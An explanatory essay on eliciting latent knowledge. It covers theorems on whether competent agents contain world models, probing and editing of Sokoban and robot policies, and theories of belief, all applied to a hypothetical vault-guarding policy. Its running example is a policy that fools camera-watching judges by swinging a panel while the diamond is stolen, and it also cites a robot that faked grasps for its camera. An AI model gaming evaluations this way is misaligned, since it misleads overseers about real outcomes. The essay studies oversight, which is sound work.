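Real agents often choose at random and rarely observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, regret must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing, since qₖ would be ½ for all k. Below that limit, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows, though the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic policies.

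The result for hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the either-or goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually get into position and swing the panel ten times, even if it never knows where it is. Only the first decision takes any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

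More importantly for the vault, the theorem's goals are still about the true states, including those the agent can't see. Cifuentes points out that an agent that is optimal only for goals about its observations may not need to know the transition probabilities. For example, if all states look the same, its best policy doesn't depend on those probabilities. Judges rewarded the vault policy based on footage, so its training goals were about observations. However well it achieves those goals, the theorem doesn't imply that it encodes what happens to the diamond.

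Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most seven successes in ten swings" covers many sequences of success and failure, and the original proof lists them all. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as r successes in a row or one failure. If p = 0.7, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row, with probability 0.343, to a single failure, with probability 0.3. It prefers the failure to four successes in a row, which have a probability of only 0.240. These two choices show an observer that p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, so p is between about 0.68 and 0.72. For a deterministic agent with regret below one half, the error of Cifuentes's estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n sets the number of attempts, compared with 1/√n in the general bound of Theorem 1.

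### Average success and what an agent has to remember

Nayebi assumes low average regret over the either-or goals instead of low worst-case regret, so the agent may fail completely on some goals, as in the experiment. The proof depends on how much regret a wrong bet causes. At k = 7, an agent that bets the wrong way has a 38.3% chance of success instead of 61.7%, which is a regret of 0.38. At k = 5, the same mistake leaves it with 15.0% instead of 85.0%, a regret of 0.82. An agent with low average regret can therefore make mistakes near the switching point, where they make the estimate slightly less precise, but seldom far from it.

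Nayebi asks what an agent must remember when it can't see the full state. In ARC's example of two vaults, one has a diamond and the other has a photograph clipped to the camera lens. An agent might have to bet on whether the footage will show a wall if the camera turns round. If its memory is the same in both vaults, it makes the same bet in both and is wrong in one. If the right bet in each vault would succeed at least 75% of the time, the agent's regret averages at least a third across the two. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore keep something in memory that distinguishes the vaults.

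This is close to what ARC concluded about a predictor. But the theorem requires a policy that bets well on what the camera will show, and such a bet is more or less a forecast. In Nayebi's setup for hidden states, the agent even places its bets through a separate output that has no effect on the environment. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that has learned only to guard the vault and would do badly on these bets.

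Even perfect bets may not reveal an agent's probabilities. In one of Nayebi's examples, a hidden state determines whether the agent will see a long run of zeros or a long run of ones. If zeros are more likely, the best bet on any question is the same whether their probability is 0.6 or 0.9. An observer can estimate the agent's probability by having it choose between a bet on zeros and a lottery with known odds. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one has in effect put the probability of zeros between 0.7 and 0.8. Nayebi proves that if an agent has low average regret on a range of such choices, they approximately reveal its probabilities for each question asked.

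Even then, some questions about consequences can't be answered. Suppose that a theft succeeds half the time whether or not the agent locks the door. This could be because half of all thieves are skilled and always succeed, while the others always fail. Or it could be because half the thieves succeed only when the door is locked, and the other half only when it is open. The transition probabilities are identical, so no bet on what will happen after an action could distinguish the two cases. But if the door was open and the diamond is gone, locking the door would have made no difference in the first case and would have saved the diamond in the second. Nayebi proves that, in general, a recovered transition model covers what will happen if the agent does something, but usually not what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had done something else.

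### Competence in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They consider suboptimal policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any level of regret short of total failure, such a policy will exceed that level on some sufficiently deep goal. This makes it harder to believe that agents satisfy Theorem 1's assumption at great depth, where its guarantee is strongest. It doesn't refute the theorem, which requires competence only up to a fixed depth and allows policies with memory.

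Lu and colleagues propose to examine one transition at a time instead. Their test offers the agent a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. With p = 0.7 and ten attempts, seven successes have a probability of 0.267 and eight have 0.233, so an optimal agent first prefers the lower number at r = 7. Their estimate is then 7.5/11, or about 0.68. If the agent's regret on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, the error is at most

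1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

which is about 0.045 for a perfect agent here. In their example with n = 100, this bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from Richens and colleagues' formula. Part of the gap probably comes from counting, since n is the number of attempts in one procedure and the depth of the goal in the other.

Their method certifies an estimate only after checking it against the true transition probability, or a good measurement of it, so people can use it to find where an agent's choices reflect the facts only if they already know those facts. In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the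 earlier experiment, the agents planned with an explicit model, which leaves open whether the same holds for agents without one.

Lu and colleagues also show that if a policy does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which it does well. For example, the vault policy keeps swinging its panel after someone has painted over the picture. Without such a check, an observer who assumed that the policy was competent would wrongly conclude that the picture was still there. The lock and the alarm pose the same problem, though there it comes from an unknown penalty rather than an error about the world.

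### The Good Regulator theorem

Claims like these are older than reinforcement learning. People often cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" as proof that any successful controller contains a model of what it controls.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves much less than its title suggests. Richens and colleagues explain that it shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model, with each action representing the state that calls for it. But the policy could prescribe the same action in every state. If locking a vault's door is always best, a controller that always locks it is a perfect regulator and, by this standard, a model of the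 vault, even though it needs no information about the vault's state.

The newer theorems exclude this case by requiring success at goals that call for different actions. A policy that answered every either-or goal with "at most k" would have about a six in a million chance of success at k = 0 with p = 0.7. Nayebi similarly requires a mixture of questions with different confident answers, because otherwise a constant policy could have low regret without distinguishing anything.

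### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents contain world models and that there is no model-free path to such agents. They also suggest that overseers could extract these models and use them to make agents safer. Their proof shows only that the policy encodes a world model, in the sense that someone can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy. They do not claim that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they decline to make "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows.

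There are reasonable grounds for calling the recovered model the agent's knowledge. The procedure has no access to the environment, so the number 0.65 must come from the policy. The information also affects the agent's success, because the agent achieves its goals only to the extent that its choices fit the true probability. On Stalnaker's account, which defines belief by dispositions to act, an agent that bets correctly at every k believes that the panel works about 70% of the time. A single choice fits many combinations of belief and desire, but known goals and thousands of choices rule out nearly all of them.

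The theorem compares the agent's choices with the real environment, so it describes only agents that are roughly right. Richens and colleagues show that the mathematics also holds for an agent with false beliefs, provided it is competent by the standards of its own model. Suppose the panel works 40% of the time, but the agent's model puts it at 70%. The agent will switch at k = 7, and the procedure will return 0.65, which reflects the agent's mistake. The procedure then seems to recover the agent's belief, but this version of the theorem assumes that the agent has a model, which is what is in dispute for a policy trained only to act.

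The case against is easiest to see with a lookup table. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and 11 ten-attempt goals for each. A table with 22,000 rows could list the right opening bet for each goal, and another 400 entries could give directions from each state to every other. Training could fill in each row separately by rewarding whichever bet succeeded more often. The finished agent would be optimal on all these goals, and anyone could recover every transition probability from it to within about 0.16. Yet the table contains no probabilities, and only the person who runs the recovery procedure calculates them. Kirsh counts information as explicit only if the system itself can readily use it, and by that standard the probabilities are hardly explicit in the agent.

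Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real network could store a table with a separate answer for each. An agent of practical size that handled all of them would have to work out many answers from something they have in common, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to contain a model. But the reason is the network's limited size, not the theorem, which would hold just as well for an agent that looked up every answer in a table.

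One way to separate the two cases is to change the panel's reliability. Suppose someone oils the panel so that it works 90% of the time, and the agent then retrains only on the goal with k = 7, until it correctly bets on more than seven successes. If its bets come from a shared estimate of the panel's reliability, its bet for k = 8 should change too, since more than eight successes are now likelier than not. An agent that uses the table would keep its old bet, because retraining on k = 7 leaves the k = 8 row unchanged. Before the panel was oiled, both agents would have made identical bets, and the recovery procedure would have returned 0.65 for each. It therefore seems better to say that a policy determines a transition model, and that the agent knows the probabilities only if something inside it serves as the shared estimate.

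## Looking for predictions inside agents trained without a predictor

Researchers can examine an agent's network internals to find out whether its choices come from a shared estimate or from something like a lookup table. They have done this most thoroughly for agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and have more recently started on robot policies.

### Probes and interventions

Suppose researchers want to know whether the SmartVault policy registers that a thief is at the pedestal. They run the policy for many episodes, record the activity of one layer at each step as a list of numbers g, and label each step by whether a thief was there. Then they train a probe on these records, leaving the policy itself unchanged. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

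l_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w_k until the answers match the labels. If the probe also does well on new episodes, the layer carries information about the thief in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

This doesn't show that the policy uses the information. To test that, the researchers intervene, which means that they edit g while the policy is running and watch what it does. If p is the probe's direction for "thief", the smallest edit that raises its score to a chosen level α is

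g′ = g + p (α − p · g) / (p · p)

For example, if the score is 4, the chosen level is 10 and p · p = 2, the edit adds 3p, which raises the score by 6. If the policy then swings the panel in an empty room, some later part of the network evidently responds to that direction.

Three different findings are easy to confuse. A probe might read out a fact about the present, such as where the thief is. It might read out a future event, such as a diamond appearing in the coming footage. Or an edit to the agent's internal state might change what the agent does as if its forecast had changed. For example, a policy would leave the panel alone if its internal state were edited to represent a blank board. Even when a probe reads out a future event, it may be detecting the event's cause rather than a forecast, as with the state that triggers the panel.

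For years, researchers have decoded facts about the present from agents trained by reward. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents playing capture the flag and could tell from the agents' internal state whether an agent was carrying the flag. In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues decoded maps from the memory of agents that had learned to navigate buildings without a camera. Such maps are useful for forecasting, but they only describe the building as it is.

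### An agent that plans in Sokoban

A Sokoban player walks around a small grid of walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent that plays this game well. Its network, a DRC, stores its memory in a grid that matches the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move, and each update is called a "tick". No part of the network was trained to predict the next board. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

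Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They labeled each of these up, down, left, right or never, based on what happened in the rest of the episode. The basic probe predicted a square's label from only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. It had 160 weights, hardly enough to solve a puzzle by itself.

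The probes' F1 scores combine the share of a probe's positive outputs that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect probe scores 1. For box pushes, the probe on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. For the agent's own steps, the probe on the last layer scored about 0.80 to 0.84. A probe given only the visible contents of the square scored zero for three of the directions. When given the eight neighbouring squares as well, it still scored only about 0.4 for pushes, while a probe on the same patch of the network's memory scored at least 0.93.

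If you draw the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a planning method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In one level, the decoded route first ran down a corridor that the box would have blocked, and a longer route soon replaced it. In another, two boxes' routes led to the same target until one switched to another target. These examples were selected, mostly from levels that the researchers designed, so they are more useful as illustrations of the process than as proof of it.

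Extra time improves the agent's plans. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded arrows better predicted what it later did, and it solved more of the difficult levels. They also built 200 levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. Without extra time, the agent fell into the trap in all 200 levels, but with a few steps to think it solved the vast majority. In a similar set, it solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to do the same with a 14-square corridor. This would be expected if a route has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

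Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

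| Layer edited | Long walk, probe's vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe's vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the probe's and often worked too, so some of the successes probably came from merely disturbing the short route. But the probe's vectors worked much more often, especially in the last layer.

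A plain 24-block network with no memory of earlier moves also seemed to form plans, refining them from layer to layer. The evidence from another game, Mini PacMan, is weaker. The probes found little sign of the original concept, and the researchers had to experiment before they found one that worked, which covers only the next 16 steps. Long plans may be less useful in this game because ghosts chase the player. But if researchers try enough concepts, one may fit by luck.

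### From probes to weights

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a similar agent and tested it on harder, standard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted over 90% of them 50 steps in advance. They also trained probes for the agent's direction at each square, the next box it would move and the next target it would fill, and used each probe to edit the network.

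| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.864 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 0.723 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.742 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.543 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an edit to a box's direction as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. This matters because edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into a wall and got it stuck. The probe for the next box was nearly as accurate as some of the successful ones, but editing the network along the direction that probe found did very little. So a probe can read information about a network's future behavior that has hardly any effect on what the network does, at least along the direction the probe found.

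Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan is typically poor when a circle starts and improves faster during the circle than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training apparently favoured circling because it gave the network time to finish its plan.

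They found no sign that the agent compares several plans by their predicted value, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in that sense. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found something closer to such a search by reading the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and 59 of them carry parts of the plan. Even without a probe, one can see that high activity in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box that reaches that square to the right.

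When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 plan channels between steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than edits made with the earlier probe. Edits to the channels about the agent's own steps changed its move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the earlier probe. The weights of that probe were spread over channels that varied with the plan but didn't drive it.

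The weights also show how the plan grows. Activity in the "box right" channel at one square raises activity in the same channel one square further right, where the push would put the box. Other weights extend the route backwards from targets, and others let it turn. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity, which stops the route and then travels back along it, erasing steps that lead to a dead end. Where two routes cross or compete, each inhibits the other until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and when they cut the inhibiting connections between the routes, both stayed active.

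### Forecast or intention

The 2025 paper describes the connections that extend a route as part of a learned transition model, and Bush and colleagues say that their agent represents the effects of its actions on the boxes. If these descriptions are right, training without a predictor has produced some forecasts. But nearly everything the probes read in Sokoban is about what the agent is going to do. If a probe reads "the box goes right from here" in the agent's state, that could be a forecast about the box or an intention to push it right. The agent usually carries out its plan, so the probe would be equally accurate in either case.

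The edits that made the agent take the long way fit an intention better than a prediction. Adding "the box takes the long route" to the network made the agent push the box along that route. The agent loses reward with every step, so if the edit had produced a forecast that the box was about to take a wastefully long route, the agent should have tried to prevent it. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly describe the plan channels as representing a propensity to move in a given direction.

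Other evidence points towards forecasts. A route that loses the competition is active for a few ticks and then disappears, so the network represents moves that it never makes. The negative activity at a dead end works much like a forecast of failure, because it makes the network give up the first step of a route that ends there. In the levels with a trap, Bush and colleagues could save the agent without giving it more time, by adding a state for "the agent steps into the corridor" at the corridor's mouth. That edit contains nothing about the box, so to get from it to pushing the box aside, the network has to take into account, in some form, that a box at the mouth would be in the way.

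In levels with boxes and targets but no player, the network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, though in some levels the routes vanished after many steps. The boxes were never going to move without a player to push them, so all these routes were false as predictions. They make more sense as ways a box could get to a target.

The Sokoban agents seem to have explicit plans, which they build using knowledge of the game's rules. A plan is a pattern of activity that a reporter could translate. The rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right is in the connections, and is tacit in Dennett's sense, much like the arithmetic in his calculator. This rule produces short-lived states about particular boxes and walls, some of which meet most of the conditions for a forecast. These states cover only what matters for getting boxes onto targets. If pushing a box also scratched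 the floor, and the scratches never affected the reward, nothing in this mechanism would register them.

Even some consequences that affect the reward are missing from the plan. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and the agent normally chooses the shorter of two routes, but its plan channels don't record a route's length. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, and the agent takes the shorter one because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the agent take the longer route. An overseer who asked why the agent normally rejects the longer route would find no comparison of the routes' expected penalties.

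These agents also aren't quite pure policies like those in the vault example, because they learned with a critic that shares the layers holding the plan. Part of their training signal therefore came from predicting reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic's output probably depends on how many squares of the plan are active. The critic doesn't choose the moves, but its training may have helped the plans form, and a network trained without a critic might have developed less of a plan for researchers to decode.

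### Robot policies

Sokoban suits this kind of research because the rules are simple, the whole board is visible, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Policies for real robots have none of these advantages, and the evidence about them is more limited.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for knowledge of state transitions in OpenVLA, a policy that outputs only actions and whose training corrected only those actions. They turned each state of the environment into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and subtracted each embedding from the next one to get a vector for the change. Probes on the policy's internal activity predicted this vector significantly better than probes given only the embeddings. Results from an earlier version of the model hint that this knowledge develops during training. They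 conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model. They describe such policies as products of reinforcement learning, although *VLA-Δ* (2026), which introduces another robot policy, notes that OpenVLA learned from demonstrations.

A probe of the policy's activity could predict the next state better than a probe given only the present state, even if the policy doesn't represent the next state at all. The policy's activity has to contain the action it is about to take, and the present state and the action together largely determine the next state. A probe given both might learn for itself that an arm moving left ends up further left.

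A better test would cover actions that the policy isn't going to take. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines one. Let x be the physical state, λ(x) the policy's internal activity, u a candidate sequence of actions and F_u(x) the state that u would lead to. The test is whether a probe can predict a quantity such as a cup's position in F_u(x) from λ(x) and u alone. According to the paper, earlier probes of robot policies tested only whether the cup's position in x could be read out. The new test is much closer to what ARC wanted to find out from the SmartVault's predictor about a plan. But success on this test, too, can reflect a prediction made by the probe rather than the policy. If λ(x) contains the cup's position and speed, a probe that also receives u may need only a little physics to work out where the cup will be.

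A related approach is to look for representations of object properties, since a heavy box and a light one respond differently to the same push. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) uses probes to test whether seven well-known policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, represent physical properties such as mass and size or merely map images and text to actions. But these properties describe the object as it is now. A policy could register that a box is heavy and grip it harder without representing what would happen if it didn't.

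A probe that reads present facts accurately can still mislead. In ordinary recordings, the object's position, the arm's position, what is hidden from view and progress through the task all change together. If the gripper is usually next to the mug late in a task, a probe can predict where the mug is from the arm alone. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how probes respond when the object's state changes in a controlled way. Probes that were very accurate on ordinary recordings sometimes responded only weakly to these changes. Adding measurements of responsiveness and context sensitivity to a model that predicts when a policy will fail made its predictions more accurate for new starting positions.

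Some developers explicitly teach a network about dynamics rather than relying on that knowledge to emerge. *VLA-Δ* does this only in pretraining, where the network learns about physical changes between the current state and a future one. The later fine-tuning corrects only actions. A successful probe for future states would not be surprising in such a policy, but it would still be worth checking whether the information survives fine-tuning and affects the actions.

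### How much a positive or negative result can show

Many of these difficulties arise because people train the probe on labels they have chosen. Richens and colleagues point out that this can leave it unclear whether a world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. Small probes and comparisons with the raw input help a lot, as in Sokoban, but they help less when the fact being probed for is a simple function of things the network must represent anyway.

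A failed probe doesn't show much either. Bush and colleagues found that their agent did form plans, but organised them by place instead of by time. Probes trained to read what it would do one to ten steps ahead did only a little better than probes on the visible board. Someone who ran only these probes might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan ahead. Similarly, researchers studying the vault policy might look for "the diamond is gone" and miss a state that groups situations in a way no human would think of.

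Interventions have their own problems. Large edits push the network into states that never occur naturally, so its behaviour may change because it has broken down. Small edits may fail because the rest of the network still carries the old information. In Sokoban, changing the plan at one square left the plan at neighbouring squares unchanged, and the agent often returned to a good route as soon as the editing stopped.

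Richens and colleagues raise the deeper objection that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks being circular. Researchers edit the supposed model and check whether the agent behaves as though the world had changed in the corresponding way. But by an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that adapts well to such changes must already have a causal model of its environment. So requiring the agent to behave this way is close to assuming that it has a world model.

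The objection is fair if researchers assume the consistency, but in the Sokoban studies they measured it. The edits could have failed, and most edits to the next box or the next target did. Edits to box pushes succeeded much more often than random edits, and researchers found this without assuming that the network had a world model. The theorem would then explain why consistent responses are good evidence, at least if they hold across a wide range of edits. A few hundred designed levels can't establish that they do.

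A similar circularity arises when researchers interpret the results, because they have to decide in advance what an agent with the edited forecast would do, which depends on its goals. If the vault policy kept swinging its panel after an edit that should have made it expect a blank board, the edited state might not be a forecast, or the policy's goal might be something other than the footage, such as keeping the thief out of view. Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the agent is competent at known goals. They acknowledge that their method can therefore miss what an agent knows if it plans badly, and that probing might succeed then.

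## Does the elicitation question have a definite answer?

Researchers can recover a transition model from an agent that succeeds at enough different goals, and they have found plans inside agents that play Sokoban. Neither result guarantees that they would find anything about consequences in the SmartVault policy, which only learned to keep the footage looking good in one building. Suppose a thief reaches the pedestal, the panel starts to swing, and an overseer asks through a reporter whether the diamond will be gone when it swings back. A sceptic could argue that the policy has no answer to give:

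1. The overseer is asking for what the policy knows about a consequence.
2. To know about a consequence, a system needs an internal state that carries that content, and it has to use that state.
3. A policy that consists only of action tendencies has no such state.
4. So an honest reporter has nothing to report.

The sceptic's conclusion could mean that the policy doesn't know what will happen to the diamond, which is a definite answer, or that there is no fact about whether it knows. If the argument works, it establishes only that the policy doesn't know. To show that there is no fact either way, the sceptic would have to argue that what knowledge requires is unsettled, or that the policy is a borderline case.

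### What the overseer wants to know

An overseer might object that they don't care what the policy knows, only whether the diamond is safe, so any reporter that answers correctly will do. Christiano and colleagues point out that such questions are about the outside world, not about what the AI is "trying" to do.

People can't check a reporter's answers in the cases that matter most. ARC hoped the reporter wouldn't have to work out the answers, because the predictor had already done so. If the policy has no information about the diamond's fate, the reporter has to forecast it itself from the camera images, and there is no special reason to trust that forecast when thefts become too clever for people to follow.

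ARC's formal statement of the problem also depends on knowledge, because it requires that the modified system not give an answer it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another. A policy that knows nothing about the diamond meets this condition whatever its reporter answers. Even a reporter that always replied "The diamond is safe" would pass, provided that adding it didn't slow the policy down much or make it worse at its job. So the sceptic is right that ELK, as ARC posed it, is about what the system knows.

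### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The claim that knowledge needs an internal state is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept at least the core of representationalism, the view that believing something typically involves having a representation of it in one's head and using it in the right ways. Dispositionalists hold instead that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what matters. If an alien called Rudolfo landed on Earth, became a tax lawyer and followed American football, it would seem natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we had no idea what was inside his head.

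In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) develops this idea using a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions we associate with a belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there for a beer, say that there is some, feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house. Believing it means matching enough of this stereotype. No single disposition is necessary, and a person who has only some of them may be in between believing and not believing.

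Someone who believed that swinging the panel would make the footage show a diamond would swing it to fool the judges and leave it alone to give an inspector a clear view. They would also be surprised by a blank board, and would expect the judges to think that the diamond was safe. The vault policy swings the panel, but as far as anyone can tell it has none of the other dispositions. On this account, it is far from fully having the belief, though it may have it to a slight degree.

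Schwitzgebel allows that someone can hold a belief without showing it if something excuses the failure. If Joe stays silent about his beer because speaking would set off a bomb, he still believes the beer is there. The policy's failure to report may be excusable in the same way, since it has no means of speaking. Its continued swinging of the painted-over panel is harder to excuse, since nothing outside the policy prevents it from stopping. Schwitzgebel counts a failure against a belief when it makes many other failures likely, as this one does.

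Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's improvements don't rescue dispositionalism. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had objected in 1957 that a belief doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. The choice between the lock and the alarm was ambiguous in the same way, and so is the vault policy's behaviour, because the policy might be swinging the panel to hide the pedestal or to frighten thieves.

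These theories are about belief, while ELK is about knowledge. Philosophers usually assume that knowing something includes believing it, but Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests that someone can know something without believing it. Even an account of belief that everyone accepts may therefore not settle what the policy knows.

### Belief as the best interpretation

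Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from prediction instead. We can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and assuming that it will act on them. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy. In his view, all there is to a system's believing something is that the belief belongs to the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour.

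Dennett does not count everything whose behaviour we can predict this way as a believer. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett rejects this example because we already knew that the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. The same is true of a policy that only swings a panel at thieves. "When a thief reaches the pedestal, the panel swings" predicts its behaviour as well as any account of what it believes.

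But perhaps nobody could list the tendencies of a policy that handles thousands of kinds of break-in, with new combinations of doors, lights and panels. The only practical way to predict it might be to assume that it will do whatever makes the footage look good. In that case, Dennett would say that it believes its actions will make the footage look good, and that this is an objective fact about it.

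Even under this generous theory, the policy may have no belief about the diamond. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system belief in the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If the policy's interest is in good footage, the panel's effect on the footage is relevant, but what happens to the diamond behind the panel is not, unless it later affects the footage.

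Two interpretations can also predict the policy's behavior equally well. For example, we might interpret the policy as wanting good footage or as wanting to keep thieves out of view. If both interpretations fit everything the policy would do, Dennett holds that there is no fact about which is correct. Whether they fit equally well is still an objective fact, so someone who reports that the question has no answer can be right or wrong.

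The sceptic can grant that the agent has beliefs in Dennett's sense and keep most of the argument. Such a belief, like a belief on Stalnaker's account, adds no state to the network for a direct translator to translate. To report it, someone has to find out what the policy would do in situations that aren't occurring.

### Whether the state is missing

A policy that consists only of action tendencies has no forecast by definition, so the sceptic's third premise is true. But engineers can't tell from the training method whether they have built such a policy. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that language models may well have beliefs, because beliefs could help them predict text. The paper extends their argument to other problem-solving systems and uses their words to conclude that the question is "largely an empirical"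 one. The Sokoban agents, for example, formed plans although no part of them was trained to predict the next board.

For some systems, the theories of belief hardly conflict. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which store representations in ordinary language and use them to choose what to do. These representations seem to be what a representationalist requires for belief, and the agent's behaviour may satisfy a dispositionalist too. The paper concludes that a wide range of theories imply that language agents have beliefs. But a policy that outputs only motor commands has no stored sentences, so a representationalist would need other evidence that it has beliefs.

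Rich behaviour could provide a definite answer. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat. The original can hardly have a belief about heat, because an engineer could connect it to a water tank and it would regulate the water level just as well. The improved version can also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes its internal structure more complicated and reduces the number of other jobs it could do. Eventually it would work in practically no other setting, and Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat.

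The basic vault policy is closer to the original thermostat. If an electrician connected the panel's wire to a sprinkler, the network would send the same command at the same moment and turn on the sprinkler. A policy that watched what the panel did, tried again if it jammed and otherwise turned off the lights would need much more internal structure. That structure might include a forecast, or it might consist only of more elaborate reactions to what has just happened. Researchers would have to examine the network's internals to find out which.

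### ARC's criteria for the vault and the gripper

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they offer seven informal criteria for deciding whether a system that gave a bad answer knew that another answer was better. If a case clearly meets all seven, they take this as strong evidence that the system knew. They don't claim that any criterion is necessary, so a system that fails one might still have known.

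To apply them, suppose that good-looking footage earns 1 and bad-looking footage earns 0, and that swinging the panel costs 0.1. The vault policy's rewards are then:

| Situation | Swing the panel | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thief at the pedestal, picture intact | 0.9 | 0 |
| Thief at the pedestal, picture painted over | −0.1 | 0 |
| Nobody there, picture intact | 0.9 | 1 |

The reporter answers that the diamond is safe while the thief leaves with it. A comparable reporter for the simulated robot from 2017, which held its gripper between the camera and an object, would answer that the object is in the robot's grasp.

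In both cases, the question is clearly about something in the world. People understand what it means for a diamond to be in a vault or for a gripper to hold an object.

*The competing answers are very different.* This also carries over, since "safe" and "stolen" are hardly close.

*The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand.* A theft leaves an empty pedestal, and a firmly gripped object rises with the arm. The judges could recognise either with a better view.

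*The AI understands how people use the relevant words.* ARC means a system that can predict what people would say about diamonds and cameras, including in hypothetical cases. The vault policy outputs motor commands, and the gripper's policy had no training in language. Engineers could train a reporter to use the words, but the reporter might understand them while the policy did not. A robot policy that began as a language model would come closer to meeting this criterion.

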